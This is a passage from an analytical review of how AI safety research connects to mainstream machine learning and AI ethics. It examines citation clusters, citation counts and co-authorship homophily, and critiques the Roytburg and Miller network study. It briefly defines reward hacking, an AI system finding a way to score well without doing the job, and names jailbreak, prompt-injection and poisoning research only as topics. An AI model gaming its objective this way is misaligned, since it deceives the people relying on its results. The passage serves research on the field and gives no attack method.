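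### Why a cluster is not a measure of contact

The algorithm puts each paper in exactly one cluster, even if the paper also has links to other clusters, so being in the ninth cluster doesn't mean that ML researchers ignored a paper.

Suppose a paper has 300 citations, 60 from the cluster on AI futures and 10 from each of 24 machine learning clusters. The algorithm would probably put it in the AI futures cluster, because no other cluster has nearly as many links to the paper, even though 80% of the citations come from machine learning.

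Toner and Acharya's study shows which papers belong together, but it does not report how many citations run between clusters in each direction. Measuring contact would require that count, because papers in separate clusters may still cite each other many times.

### *Concrete Problems* as a bridge

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), the second most cited paper in the ninth cluster, is a good test case because it was written for ML researchers. The six people who wrote it had mainstream affiliations. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley.

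In Olah (2016), *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post on Google's research blog, the stated aim was to ground worries about AI in "real machine learning research", since most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and speculative. The paper did this by recasting the subject as accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. It then sorted five problems by where they come from:

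- The designers may have chosen the wrong objective. The system then causes side effects that the objective ignores, or finds a way to score well without doing the job (reward hacking).
- The right objective may be too expensive to check often, so the system has to learn from limited supervision.
- The system may misbehave while learning, either by trying something dangerous or by meeting situations unlike those it trained on.

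An ML researcher could work on any of these problems without having an opinion about superintelligence. The safety community also liked the paper. Krakovna (2016) called it a milestone in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, published on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk. She noted that the problems mattered for both near-term and long-term safety, from cleaning robots to higher-stakes applications.

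The evidence on whether the paper connected AI safety with academic machine learning is ambiguous. It was written by AI researchers for AI researchers, but it was clustered with work by Kurzweil and Bostrom. This could be because most of the people who cited it were interested in AI risk, or because ML researchers cited it widely but from many different specialties, as in the invented example above. A breakdown of the citing papers by field would show which explanation is right, but nobody seems to have published one.

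The vocabulary of *Concrete Problems* did spread. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) is about how to score machine-written text, a standard problem in language processing. Gehrmann, a researcher at Bloomberg, cites *Concrete Problems* for the term "reward hacking" and applies the term to translation and summarisation systems of the 2010s, which had learned to produce clumsy text that scored well. This is a single example, but it shows how an idea from the safety literature can become ordinary technical language.

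### Counting citations to safety papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, publishes the most widely available totals. It trained a classifier to recognise safety articles in CSET's database, using a very broad definition of safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 AI safety articles published between 2018 and 2023, around 2% of all AI research. The average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article.

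An earlier ETO release, *The state of global AI safety research*, counted about 30,000 articles for 2017–2022, with an average of 33 citations compared with the same average of 16. The safety average later fell, probably because so many articles appeared in 2023 and had little time to be cited. ETO has since updated the underlying data to cover 2019–2024, as described in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

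These figures reflect a set of topics more than a community. The earlier release listed algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning among the prominent clusters. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most safety articles in the later release.

The share of research that counts as safety also depends heavily on the definition. The eight clusters that Toner and Acharya found made up less than 1% of AI research. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) counted nearly 50,000 safety papers among the roughly 250,000 papers on language models that appeared in the two years after ChatGPT's release, or about a fifth.

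Safety articles could have the higher average, 28 citations against 16, because ML researchers cite them often or because safety researchers cite one another often. The averages don't show where the citations come from, so they can't establish that the rest of AI takes a strong interest in safety.

Simple arithmetic loosely limits the second possibility. The 45,000 articles, with 28 citations each, have about 1.26 million citations in total. If all of these came from within the set, each article would have to cite an average of 28 others, which would fill a large part of an ordinary reference list. Some of the citations therefore very probably came from outside the set, but that includes safety articles from 2024 onwards, and there would be many of those in a field that quadrupled in five years.

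A few heavily cited papers can also account for much of an average. If 1% of the safety articles had 1,500 citations each and the rest averaged 13, the average for all of them would be about 28. A typical safety article would then have fewer citations than the average AI article.

Chu and colleagues counted the papers that cited AI safety work and the scientific fields those papers came from. Their sample was 31 benchmarks (standard tests) for the safety of language models and 382 other safety papers, each about one of three problems: prompts that get around a model's safeguards, hidden instructions in the text a model reads, or false statements that a model makes up.

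The benchmarks and the other papers did not differ noticeably in how many fields cited them. Among the benchmarks, the number of citing fields rose almost exactly in step with total citations. A paper with more citations has more chances to be cited in a field such as medicine or law, so the number of fields adds almost no information beyond the citation count.

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found something similar for papers at ICLR. One group of papers was cited so often that it reached many outside fields, even though most of its citations came from within AI. Less cited groups reached fewer fields but got a larger share of their citations from outside AI.

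A count of fields cannot show how much AI safety and machine learning papers cite each other, because both literatures belong to computer science.

### What a citation can mean

Even a complete list of who cites whom would need interpretation. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), a study of citations in NLP, uses labels from the search engine Semantic Scholar that show whether a paper is cited as background, for its method, or to compare results. The labels also mark citations that seem to have strongly influenced the new paper, but they don't show whether its author agrees with the cited paper or is criticising it.

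Training with human feedback is the best-known example of a method that spread without the safety concerns that motivated it. Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and his colleagues introduced its modern form in 2017, for games and simulated robots. People compared pairs of clips, and the system learned to predict which behaviour they would prefer. In 2018 Jan Leike and others proposed this kind of learned "reward model" as a research direction for aligning AI agents. OpenAI used the method to summarise text in 2020 and to train its InstructGPT models in 2022, and it became a normal stage in building chatbots.

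Gehrmann's opening paragraph cites the 2017 work as the reference for training with human feedback. An engineer who wants a more helpful chatbot has to cite it too, whether or not they are interested in alignment. Such citations are evidence that safety research influenced mainstream ML, perhaps more deeply through this work than through any other, but not that the people citing it read other safety papers or share its authors' concerns.

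Benchmarks attract the same kind of citation. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks, who went on to direct the Center for AI Safety, released MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, with Steinhardt and others. For years developers routinely reported their models' scores on it as a measure of capability, which meant citing a paper by safety researchers.

Chu and colleagues found signs that authors also cite safety benchmarks largely for practical reasons. Benchmarks with working code gained citations faster than those with no accessible code, but code quality made no detectable difference. The best predictor of citations they reported was the standing of a benchmark's most prominent author. These are correlations among only 31 benchmarks, so they cannot show why anyone cited a particular benchmark.

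It can also be hard to tell whether a paper cites research because it used it or as a courtesy. Mosbach and colleagues examined the 50 most cited NLP papers on topics other than interpretability. Many cited interpretability research, but according to Semantic Scholar's labels, 28 of the 50 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper. Citations from ML papers to safety papers probably include a similar mixture of use and courtesy.

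### Does mechanistic interpretability ignore earlier work?

The NLP researchers' complaint about mechanistic interpretability is largely about missing citations, so it ought to be possible to settle the dispute by counting.

Saphra and Wiegreffe support the complaint with examples. One concerns activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another to see whether the output changes. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. They also observe that popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability often start their account of language models in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers may never learn about earlier work.

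They also offer a partial excuse. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when he was studying image models. The usual method for those models was to highlight the pixels that mattered most to a network's answer, so analysing the network's internal circuits was a real change. When his group turned to language models in 2021, other researchers had already spent years studying individual neurons and layers in them.

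Machine learning researchers outside safety also overlooked NLP. Saphra had earlier found that more than three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the main NLP conferences. Some of the neglect that NLP researchers blamed on the safety community may therefore have been common across machine learning.

Mosbach and colleagues produced the largest citation study in this area. They collected every paper from ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences, between 2018 and 2023, then added every paper that those papers cited or that cited them. This gave a network of 185,384 papers. A classifier used titles and abstracts to assign the added papers to topics. It correctly identified whether a paper belonged to interpretability and analysis 78% of the time on one test set and 88% on another.

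Most citations to interpretability papers came from papers on other topics, as in other parts of NLP. Interpretability papers often lay on the shortest paths between other papers, and their typical score on this measure, called betweenness, was second only to that of papers on large language models. In a survey of 138 people, mostly NLP researchers, 60% of those who did not work on interpretability said that it had given them research ideas.

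This is good evidence that the older tradition was prominent within NLP. Anyone who had searched the NLP literature properly would have found it, so leaving it out is hard to excuse on grounds of obscurity. But the study doesn't test the complaint about how mechanistic researchers cite NLP, because it measures how NLP researchers cite interpretability work.

The network is also poorly suited to finding the missing citations, because Mosbach and colleagues started from NLP conferences and did not systematically cover forum posts, company blogs or papers from the general ML conferences, where a lot of mechanistic work appeared. Their results do show a little influence in the other direction. The influential ideas they mention include the "residual stream", a way of describing how the layers of a language model pass information along, which comes from a 2021 report by Anthropic researchers.

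A fair test would compare mechanistic and older-style papers on the same technique and count how many of the relevant earlier NLP papers each one cites. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish the two groups by whether a paper's lead authors entered the field through the safety community or through NLP conferences. Nobody appears to have done this count, so although the complaint is well supported for particular papers, it is not known how common the problem was or whether mechanistic papers were worse than other ML papers about language.

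The two groups have since moved closer. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that NLP researchers began to call their work mechanistic, partly because students and funders wanted it, and that mechanistic workshops invited established NLP researchers to speak. *Unboxing the Black Box* notes that authors now often classify probing as a mechanistic method. Probing means training a small classifier to read information out of a model's internal state, and NLP researchers had used it for years before the newcomers arrived.

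*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) had authors from both universities and safety organisations such as Apollo Research and METR. One author, Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University, also co-wrote the citation study by Mosbach and colleagues.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) deliberately traces the subject's history back before 2020, to papers from as early as 1986. It describes scattered research communities coming together under the term "mechanistic interpretability". This is a clear change from tutorials that began the history in 2021. But readers expect a survey to cover the history, and an ordinary research paper may still leave it out.

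The new labels will also make any later count harder to interpret. If NLP researchers start calling their papers mechanistic but cite the same work as before, the average mechanistic paper will cite more NLP research, even if the people who prompted the complaint haven't changed what they read.

### Citations between safety and general machine learning

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted citations between safety papers and general ML papers in both directions. One reader of *What holds AI safety together*, an analysis of co-authorship among safety researchers, suggested complementing it with a citation network. The alignment preprints that Kirchner and colleagues collected cited well over a thousand other arXiv papers, so safety researchers do cite work from outside their own literature. How much ML researchers cite them in return is unknown.

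Gehrmann's study of reward models is the closest substitute. Reward models, which became popular through the human-feedback research described above, score a model's output during training. Evaluation metrics, which NLP researchers have developed for decades, similarly score output after training. Gehrmann wanted to know whether researchers working on reward models and those working on evaluation metrics read each other's work.

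For each year from 2021 to 2025, Gehrmann took up to 300 papers on metrics and up to 300 on reward models, and looked at roughly 10,000 of their citations. He classed a cited paper as being about metrics if its title or abstract contained the word "metric", and about reward models if it contained "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy". Fewer than 10% of citations went from one subject to the other. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to other reward-model papers, compared with 15–20% for citations between metrics papers.

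The reward-model papers mostly cited work from ML conferences and seldom cited work from NLP or computer vision. They were well connected to mainstream ML but not to the NLP researchers who worked on the most similar problem. Mechanistic interpretability researchers similarly favored ML conferences over NLP and computer vision ones.

Reward models and evaluation metrics are imperfect proxies for safety and mainstream ML research. By 2025 many people with no interest in safety worked on reward models, and evaluation metrics are a small part of mainstream research. The keywords "policy" and "reinforcement" also appear throughout reinforcement learning, so the 40% probably includes many papers unrelated to reward models.

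Gehrmann also tested whether the separation did any harm. A recent benchmark tested whether reward models could identify which of two translations people had preferred. Its creators concluded that the harder cases needed more sophisticated methods, but they had not tried any existing translation metric. Gehrmann ran one that was three years old and far smaller than the leading models. On translations into Chinese, it scored 86%, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, and on translations into German it roughly matched the best model. On translations into English, it scored 59%, well below GPT-4o's 71% from German and 77% from Chinese. The older research would have helped the benchmark's creators, but it had not solved their problem.

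Gehrmann's percentages are not corrected for chance, and some separation is normal between any two specialties. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) measured this separation for three parts of mainstream AI, using papers from 2015 to 2024. Researchers in NLP, general ML and computer vision each cited their own community 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would have by picking papers at random. Citations between communities were well below the random level, except those from vision to general ML, which were close to it. NLP and vision cited each other the least relative to chance.

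Safety researchers would look unusual only if they favoured their own work clearly more than NLP or vision researchers do. But comparing a field's self-citation rate with the rate expected at random can mislead when the field is this small. If safety makes up 2% of AI research, safety researchers who gave 10% of their citations to other safety papers would be citing their own field at five times the random rate, about twice the level in NLP or vision, while still giving 90% of their citations to the rest of AI.

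## Co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics researchers

Writing a paper with someone takes much more contact than citing them. The best-known count of joint papers involving safety researchers is Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!*, which maps co-authorship across six years of AI conference papers. They released it in December 2025 and published it in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

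The study found that more than 80% of collaborations were within either the AI safety or the AI ethics community. It did not directly measure collaboration between safety and mainstream ML researchers. The same method could be used to study that, but it would have the same problems.

Safety and ethics researchers both want to prevent AI from doing harm, but Roytburg and Miller describe two arguments that divide them. Some ethics researchers argue that worrying about unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers complain that ethics papers call for "justice" or "inclusivity" without saying what a developer should change in a model. Roytburg and Miller think these disputes underlie the separation they measured, but their co-authorship data cannot show whether this is true.

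### From 102,329 papers to 4,564 authors

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published at twelve venues between 2020 and 2025. Four of the venues were general conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) and five were NLP venues. The other three were FAccT and AIES, the main AI ethics conferences, and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning. The databases Roytburg and Miller used did not yet include the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML.

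They left out preprints, partly because many conference papers also exist as preprints and would have been counted twice. They also thought the only practical way to find relevant preprints was to follow links from known authors, which would have distorted a study of those links.

To find the safety and ethics papers, they first searched titles and abstracts for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. The safety list included "reward hacking" and "existential risk", but also everyday terms such as "testing" and "validation". The ethics list included "algorithmic bias", "hate speech" and "copyright". They kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one keyword.

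They tested the keywords on 225 hand-labelled papers, 75 each on safety, ethics and unrelated topics. The keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, with false-positive rates of 41% and 56%. The match rates for safety and ethics papers are probably too high, because the test papers came from the same surveys as the keywords. The false-positive rates cannot hold for ordinary ML papers, since only 12% of the full corpus passed the search.

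A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read the title and abstract of each remaining paper and decided whether its main contribution was to safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and agreed with it on 109 and 113 of them. They agreed with each other on 111, or 92.5%. (The study calls this last figure Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance, but it is exactly the uncorrected rate of agreement.)

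The second filter therefore seems to have removed false positives well, but it could not recover papers that the keywords had missed, including perhaps a fifth or more of the ethics papers. The model accepted 98% of the ICLR papers that reached it but only 53% of those from NeurIPS, a similar conference, and the study does not explain the difference.

Roytburg and Miller went back to the keywords to decide which side each paper was on:

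paper score = safety keywords matched / all keywords matched

A paper that matched "algorithmic fairness", "group fairness" and "validation" would score 1/3. They called papers with a score of 1 pure safety, those with a score of 0 pure ethics, and those in between mixed. They scored each author by combining the scores of that author's papers, and dropped anyone with only one paper in the collection, which removed 78% of the authors and left 4,564.

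| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (45%) | 2,959 (46%) | 609 (9%) |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 (27%) | 1,003 (22%) | 2,328 (51%) |

Only about one paper in ten used the vocabulary of both fields, but 51% of repeat authors used both across their papers. If authors picked their topics at random, that share would be 59% with two papers each and 81% with three. The real figure is lower, so authors do specialise, but it is closer to random than one would expect if the two communities hardly met.

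Imprecise keywords could explain some of this. A fairness researcher who mentions "testing" in one abstract is counted as a mixed author even with no contact with safety research. Either many people work on both subjects or the labels are unreliable, and either possibility matters for the results that follow.

### Where 83.1% comes from

Roytburg and Miller measured homophily in the co-authorship network of the 4,564 authors and in a network linking papers that share an author.

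In the author network, 83.1% of ties were between researchers in the same group. Of the ties that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher. For ethics researchers, the equivalent share was 68.2%. The overall share is higher than both because each tie between the groups lowers both groups' shares but is counted only once in the total.

The overall figure follows from the other two. Set the number of ties between the groups to 1, and let S and E be the number of ties inside safety and inside ethics:

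S / (S + 1) = 0.735, so S = 0.735 / 0.265 = 2.77

E / (E + 1) = 0.682, so E = 0.682 / 0.318 = 2.14

homophily = (2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831

The same calculation reproduces every other overall figure the study gives for either network, to within rounding. This strongly suggests that the study's calculation used only two groups, with no separate category for mixed authors.

We can also work out how much homophily to expect by chance. Each tie inside a group has two ends there, and each tie between groups has one end in each. Safety therefore has 2 × 2.77 + 1 = 6.54 ends and ethics has 2 × 2.14 + 1 = 5.28, or 55.3% and 44.7% of the total. Random pairing would keep 0.553² + 0.447² = 50.6% of ties within a group, so the assortativity coefficient is:

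r = (0.831 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) = 0.66

That is slightly above the 0.62 that Newman gave for the race and ethnicity of San Francisco couples. Taken at face value, it means strong separation. The figures for the paper network are lower:

| | Author network | Paper network |
|---|---|---|
| Homophily, all ties | 83.1% | 71.2% |
| Homophily, ties involving safety | 73.5% | 46.5% |
| Homophily, ties involving ethics | 68.2% | 61.6% |
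| Expected by chance (calculated as above) | 51% | 52% |
| r (calculated as above) | 0.66 | 0.40 |

More than half of the ties that involve a safety paper connect it to an ethics paper, and 46.5% connect it to another safety paper. Random pairing would keep only about 25% of those ties within safety, so safety papers are tied to each other more often than chance would predict, but the two literatures are not isolated from each other.

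Roytburg and Miller attribute the difference between the two networks to a small number of "bridge" authors who write for both sides and so connect many papers. That may be right, but another possible explanation is how they labelled the authors.

### Co-authors share part of their label

An author's label comes from their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, which pushes both of their labels in the same direction. The method therefore produces some homophily even if researchers have no preference about whom they work with.

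Suppose that everyone has written three papers, that a coin flip decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and that authors belong to whichever side has the majority of their papers. Take two authors who have written one paper together, and say it is a safety paper. The first author counts as a safety researcher unless both of their other papers are about ethics, so the probability is 3/4. The same goes for the second author. The probability that their labels agree is:

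(3/4)² + (1/4)² = 10/16 = 62.5%

Two strangers would agree 50% of the time. In this imaginary field topics are completely random, yet r is 0.25.

The effect grows when people collaborate repeatedly. If two authors have three papers each and wrote two of them together, they agree 75% of the time. The effect shrinks when people have written more papers. Authors with five papers each and one in common agree 57% of the time. If everyone had written a single paper, all co-authors would agree. Roytburg and Miller gave this extreme case as one of their reasons for dropping authors with a single paper, but the problem remains for authors with two or three.

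The labels are also puzzling because, under them, homophily among strictly pure authors would be exactly 100%. A pure safety author has written only pure safety papers, and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers, so a paper they wrote together would have to be both purely safety and purely ethics, which is impossible.

Since the reported figure is 83.1%, the ties between groups must involve some of the 2,328 mixed authors, whom the study assigned to a side. The published version says only that each author's score combines the scores of their papers, and gives no cut-off for assigning a side. The public code may contain the rule.

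According to the study's text, more than four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused" on safety or ethics. This seems inconsistent with a network in which most authors are mixed. If the study split authors at a score of 0.5, a joint paper by people who score 0.49 and 0.51 would count as a collaboration between the communities, though their records are nearly identical, while one by people who score 0.51 and 1 would count as a collaboration within safety.

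### A fairer null model

Roytburg and Miller compared their network with two null models, shuffling the authors' labels 1,000 times and rewiring the ties 1,000 times. The real network had more homophily than the random ones, with p-values far below 0.01.

Both null models remove the built-in effect along with everything else. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between an author's label and their papers, so co-authors are no more likely than chance to share a label. Rewiring gives authors new co-authors with whom they share no paper. Given enough authors, the imaginary field in which coin flips decide the topics would therefore pass both tests easily.

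A better null model would shuffle the labels of the papers:

1. Keep the real list of authors for every paper.
2. Deal the papers' scores out again at random, perhaps only among papers from the same conference and year.
3. Work out each author's label from their new scores, using the original rule.
4. Calculate homophily, and repeat many times.

| Null model | What stays the same | What is random | Do co-authors still share part of their label? |
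|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle author labels | Who wrote with whom | Each author's side | No |
| Rewire ties | Each author's side and number of co-authors | Who wrote with whom | No |
| Shuffle paper scores | Who wrote each paper | Each paper's subject | Yes |

If the new baseline were 62.5%, as in the example with three papers each, the corrected measure of separation would be (0.831 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.55. That would still be large, and good evidence that the two groups are separate. But the real baseline could be higher or lower, depending on how many papers people have written and how often they work with the same co-authors.

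Another solution is to label both people in each pair of co-authors using only the papers they did not write together. In the coin-flip field, agreement would go back to 50%. But two people who always publish together would have no labels, so close teams would drop out of the results.

The paper network avoids the problem because a paper's keywords don't depend on who else its authors have written with. That makes 0.40 more trustworthy than 0.66. But the paper network measures whether individuals stick to one subject, which is somewhat different from whether they work with people from the other side. It also gives a lot of weight to prolific people, since an author with 20 papers creates 190 ties between those papers.

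### Do a few people hold the two fields together?

The study's second main claim is that contact between safety and ethics is fragile and depends on a small elite. For each pair of one safety author and one ethics author, Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chain of co-authors connecting them. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors were on 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5% were on 88.1%. The abstract attributes the 88.1% figure to 5% of papers, but the results are about authors.

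These percentages would be nearly as high however one divided the authors in two, because someone with a hundred co-authors will be on many of the shortest paths between any two groups of people. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the paths between groups and the top 5% were on 86.4%. The real values are higher by about 5 and 2 percentage points, which are statistically significant but small differences.

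Rewiring the ties lowered the figures further, to 38.3% and 77.0%. So the real network relies on its best-connected members more than a random network in which everybody had the same number of co-authors would. This describes how AI researchers collaborate in general, and we can learn little from it about safety and ethics in particular.

Roytburg and Miller then removed the 100 best-connected authors, and the share of paths through the top 1% fell from 58.0% to zero. The top 1% of 4,564 authors is about 46 people, so removing the top 100 brings this share to zero however many other paths remain. The share is also zero in both null models. The blogger bradleclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, took the drop to mean that removing the top 1% leaves the two communities "completely disconnected", but the share doesn't measure whether they are still connected.

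The results for the top 5% are more informative:

| Authors removed | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

After 200 removals, Roytburg and Miller's connectivity figure has dropped by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 in the null model with shuffled labels and 59 in the one with rewired ties. These numbers contradict their statement that connectivity falls much faster in the real network than in the null models. The figures are shares of paths that run through particular people, so they don't measure how many safety and ethics authors can still reach each other.

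Better evidence for the claim of fragility is that homophily rose as well-connected authors were removed, reaching 90.7% after 400 removals. Those 400 authors, about 9% of the network, must therefore have had more than their share of the ties between the two groups.

Part of the rise may again come from the labels. People with many co-authors tend to have written many papers, so removing them leaves people with few papers, among whom the built-in agreement is stronger. In the paper network, which doesn't have this problem, removing the 400 most connected papers raised homophily only from 71.2% to 74.7%. Safety papers became more separate, with their homophily rising from 46.5% to 62.0%, while ethics papers became slightly less separate.

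### How far apart the authors are

If the two communities were separate, one would expect longer chains of co-authors between them than within them. Roytburg and Miller report that the average lengths were similar, but that the distribution for mixed pairs (one safety author and one ethics author) was shifted towards longer distances. They also counted how many pairs of authors were connected within a given number of steps, where a step is one tie between co-authors:

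| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Up to 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Up to 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

The study emphasises the figure of 16.9%, which is below the 21.5% it calculated for random labels. But within five steps, and also within seven, an ethics author is more likely to be connected to a safety author than to another ethics author. The obvious pattern is that safety authors are close to one another while ethics authors are scattered.

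Within three steps, mixed pairs were the least connected of the three types of pair. By seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and the average for the two groups was only one percentage point and no longer statistically significant. This pattern fits with researchers choosing their direct co-authors from their own side, while longer chains pass through the same large, well-connected part of the field whichever side they start from.

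The 21.5% is itself hard to reconcile with the other numbers. Shuffling the labels makes a mixed pair the same as any random pair of authors, so the expected figure ought to be the average for all pairs. If half of the authors were on each side, that average would be:

0.25 × 23.6% + 0.25 × 15.0% + 0.5 × 16.9% = 18.1%

A baseline of 21.5% would require safety researchers to make up more than 80% of authors, which is far from the numbers the study reports. A possible explanation is that the real pairs included only pure authors, while the shuffling also gave labels to mixed authors, who have probably written more papers and have more co-authors. If so, much of the gap between 16.9% and 21.5% would come from leaving out people who work on both subjects. Mixed pairs would be only a little less connected than random ones if the baseline were about 18%.

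### Who counts as a safety researcher

Roytburg and Miller gave the language model a definition of safety that covered robustness and interpretability as well as the alignment of advanced systems, so their safety community is much broader than the group of people who worry about catastrophic risk. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) applied a narrower definition to most of the same papers and agreed with 27% of the safety labels and 81% of the ethics labels.

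Many of the "safety researchers" in the network may therefore be ordinary ML researchers who study, for example, how well image classifiers work on noisy images. If they seldom write papers with ethicists, it is probably because their research topics have little in common, rather than because two movements disagree about which risks matter most.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* compares AI safety and AI ethics by how papers in each field discuss the other. It covers all 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from safety organisations that Roytburg and Miller would have left out. A language model read nearly all of the papers in full and gave each one a score from 1 to 4 for how seriously it engaged with the other field, and another for how far it combined ideas from both.

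By this measure, 95.4% of the papers were "disengaged", with low scores for both. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field at all. Of those that did, about 85% mentioned it only in passing. Only 163 papers went further:

- 72 placed the concerns of both fields side by side without discussing how they relate.
- 59 tried to connect them, for instance by using a safety method to study an ethical question.
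- 32 attacked the other field's approach. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to do so.

The 59 connecting papers concentrated on questions of value, such as whose preferences an AI system should learn. About 31% of them dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None dealt with robustness, a topic of 20% of the disengaged papers. The two fields connect where their subjects overlap, and much of technical safety research has no obvious counterpart in ethics.

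The scores depend on judgment. When the study's two researchers scored a sample themselves, their initial agreement was only moderate (kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the language model's reasons and changed some of their scores, which makes the later figures a weaker check on the model. The 95.4% figure also has no baseline. Most papers on translation presumably don't engage seriously with research on image recognition either, so the figure alone doesn't establish a schism.

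The co-authorship study has the same gap. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between safety and ethics are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the two fields are separate even though their themes overlap. That conclusion would be better supported if we knew r for another pair of specialties at the same conferences, and whether people who study the same topic still divide into two camps. Explanation would be a good topic for the second test, because safety researchers study how to interpret a model's inner workings and ethics researchers study how to explain its decisions to the people they affect.

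Their recommendations depend on this conclusion. They propose conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both sides. They also suggest shared benchmarks that test, for example, whether a model both resists attempts to get around its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. The tracks would produce more co-authorship ties, but if the two groups are separate mostly because they study different subjects, those ties would not mean that a social barrier had been removed.

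### What it leaves out: the rest of machine learning

Roytburg and Miller discarded 95,887 of their 102,329 papers (94%) because the papers were about neither safety nor ethics. These were the mainstream machine learning papers, so the study doesn't measure how separate safety researchers are from mainstream ML researchers, and it would be wrong to quote the 83.1% figure as if it did.

The network includes only papers on safety or ethics, so it doesn't distinguish mainstream ML researchers who sometimes work on safety from specialists who do nothing else. That distinction is what a study of safety and mainstream ML would most need. For example, an ML professor with 30 conference papers, two of them about robustness, is classified as a safety researcher, just like someone who has spent a whole career on AI safety. The network leaves out her other 28 papers, along with her closest colleague,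 who wrote those papers with her and has never worked on safety or ethics.

The study also does not show whether separation is increasing or decreasing, because it combines all six years in one network. Nearly half of the papers are from 2024 and 2025, but a rise in joint work during those years would be mixed in with the earlier data.

Researchers could study both questions with the original corpus by keeping the general papers instead of discarding them. They would mark each of the 102,329 papers as safety or not, label the authors by their records, and compare the ties with a null model that shuffles the papers' labels. The 2,874 pure safety papers make up only 2.8% of the corpus, so plain homophily would be high even under random mixing. Researchers would therefore have to use r or look only at the ties that involve safety researchers. Repeating the calculation for each year would show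 any trend.

The data Roytburg and Miller released cover only the filtered papers, but the rest came from public databases of conference proceedings, so anyone could collect them again. Deciding which papers count as safety research would be harder. A definition that included most work on robustness would inevitably make safety and mainstream ML look well connected, because many researchers would be counted in both groups.

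## Co-authorship among universities, companies and non-profits in safety research

Safety researchers work at universities, companies and non-profits. If those at companies and non-profits rarely wrote papers with people at universities, they would probably have little contact with academic machine learning.

In 2026 Anna Thieser, a sociology PhD student at Columbia University, and a fellow student posted *What holds AI safety together*, an analysis of who wrote 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers had 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. The students chose the papers by hand, looking for those that people in the field regard as its canon. They began with landmark papers, followed X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and searched Google Scholar for the work of prominent researchers. They then checked their list against LessWrong's selection of its best posts on AI safety, the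 reading that Russell's centre at Berkeley recommends, a Harvard syllabus by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks.

The students presented the data as provisional and asked readers to point out errors and missing papers. They promised updated networks, which do not seem to have appeared.

### What the students found

More than 95% of people in the author network belong to one connected component, although academic and company authors form distinct clusters inside it. Authors who listed more than one affiliation across their papers made up less than 10% of the total, but more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness, which measures how often a person is on the shortest paths between others. Most had changed employer in mid-career, and fewer were graduate students who had left university for a first job elsewhere.

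In a second network, two institutions are tied if their staff wrote a paper together. The strength of the tie is ln(1 + a × b), where a and b are the numbers of authors from each institution. Five authors from each give a strength of 3.3, while nine from one and one from the other give 2.3. The students assumed that five people on each side have more contact than nine people with a single outsider. This network connects 347 of the 363 institutions (95.6%).

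The students ranked institutions by eigenvector centrality, which is high for an institution whose partners are well connected. Elite universities ranked highest. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had the most papers but ranked much lower, which the students took as a sign of insularity. The assortativity coefficient was 0.087, close to the 0 expected if institutions chose partners at random. The students do not name the attribute they based it on, but their discussion implies that it was the type of institution.

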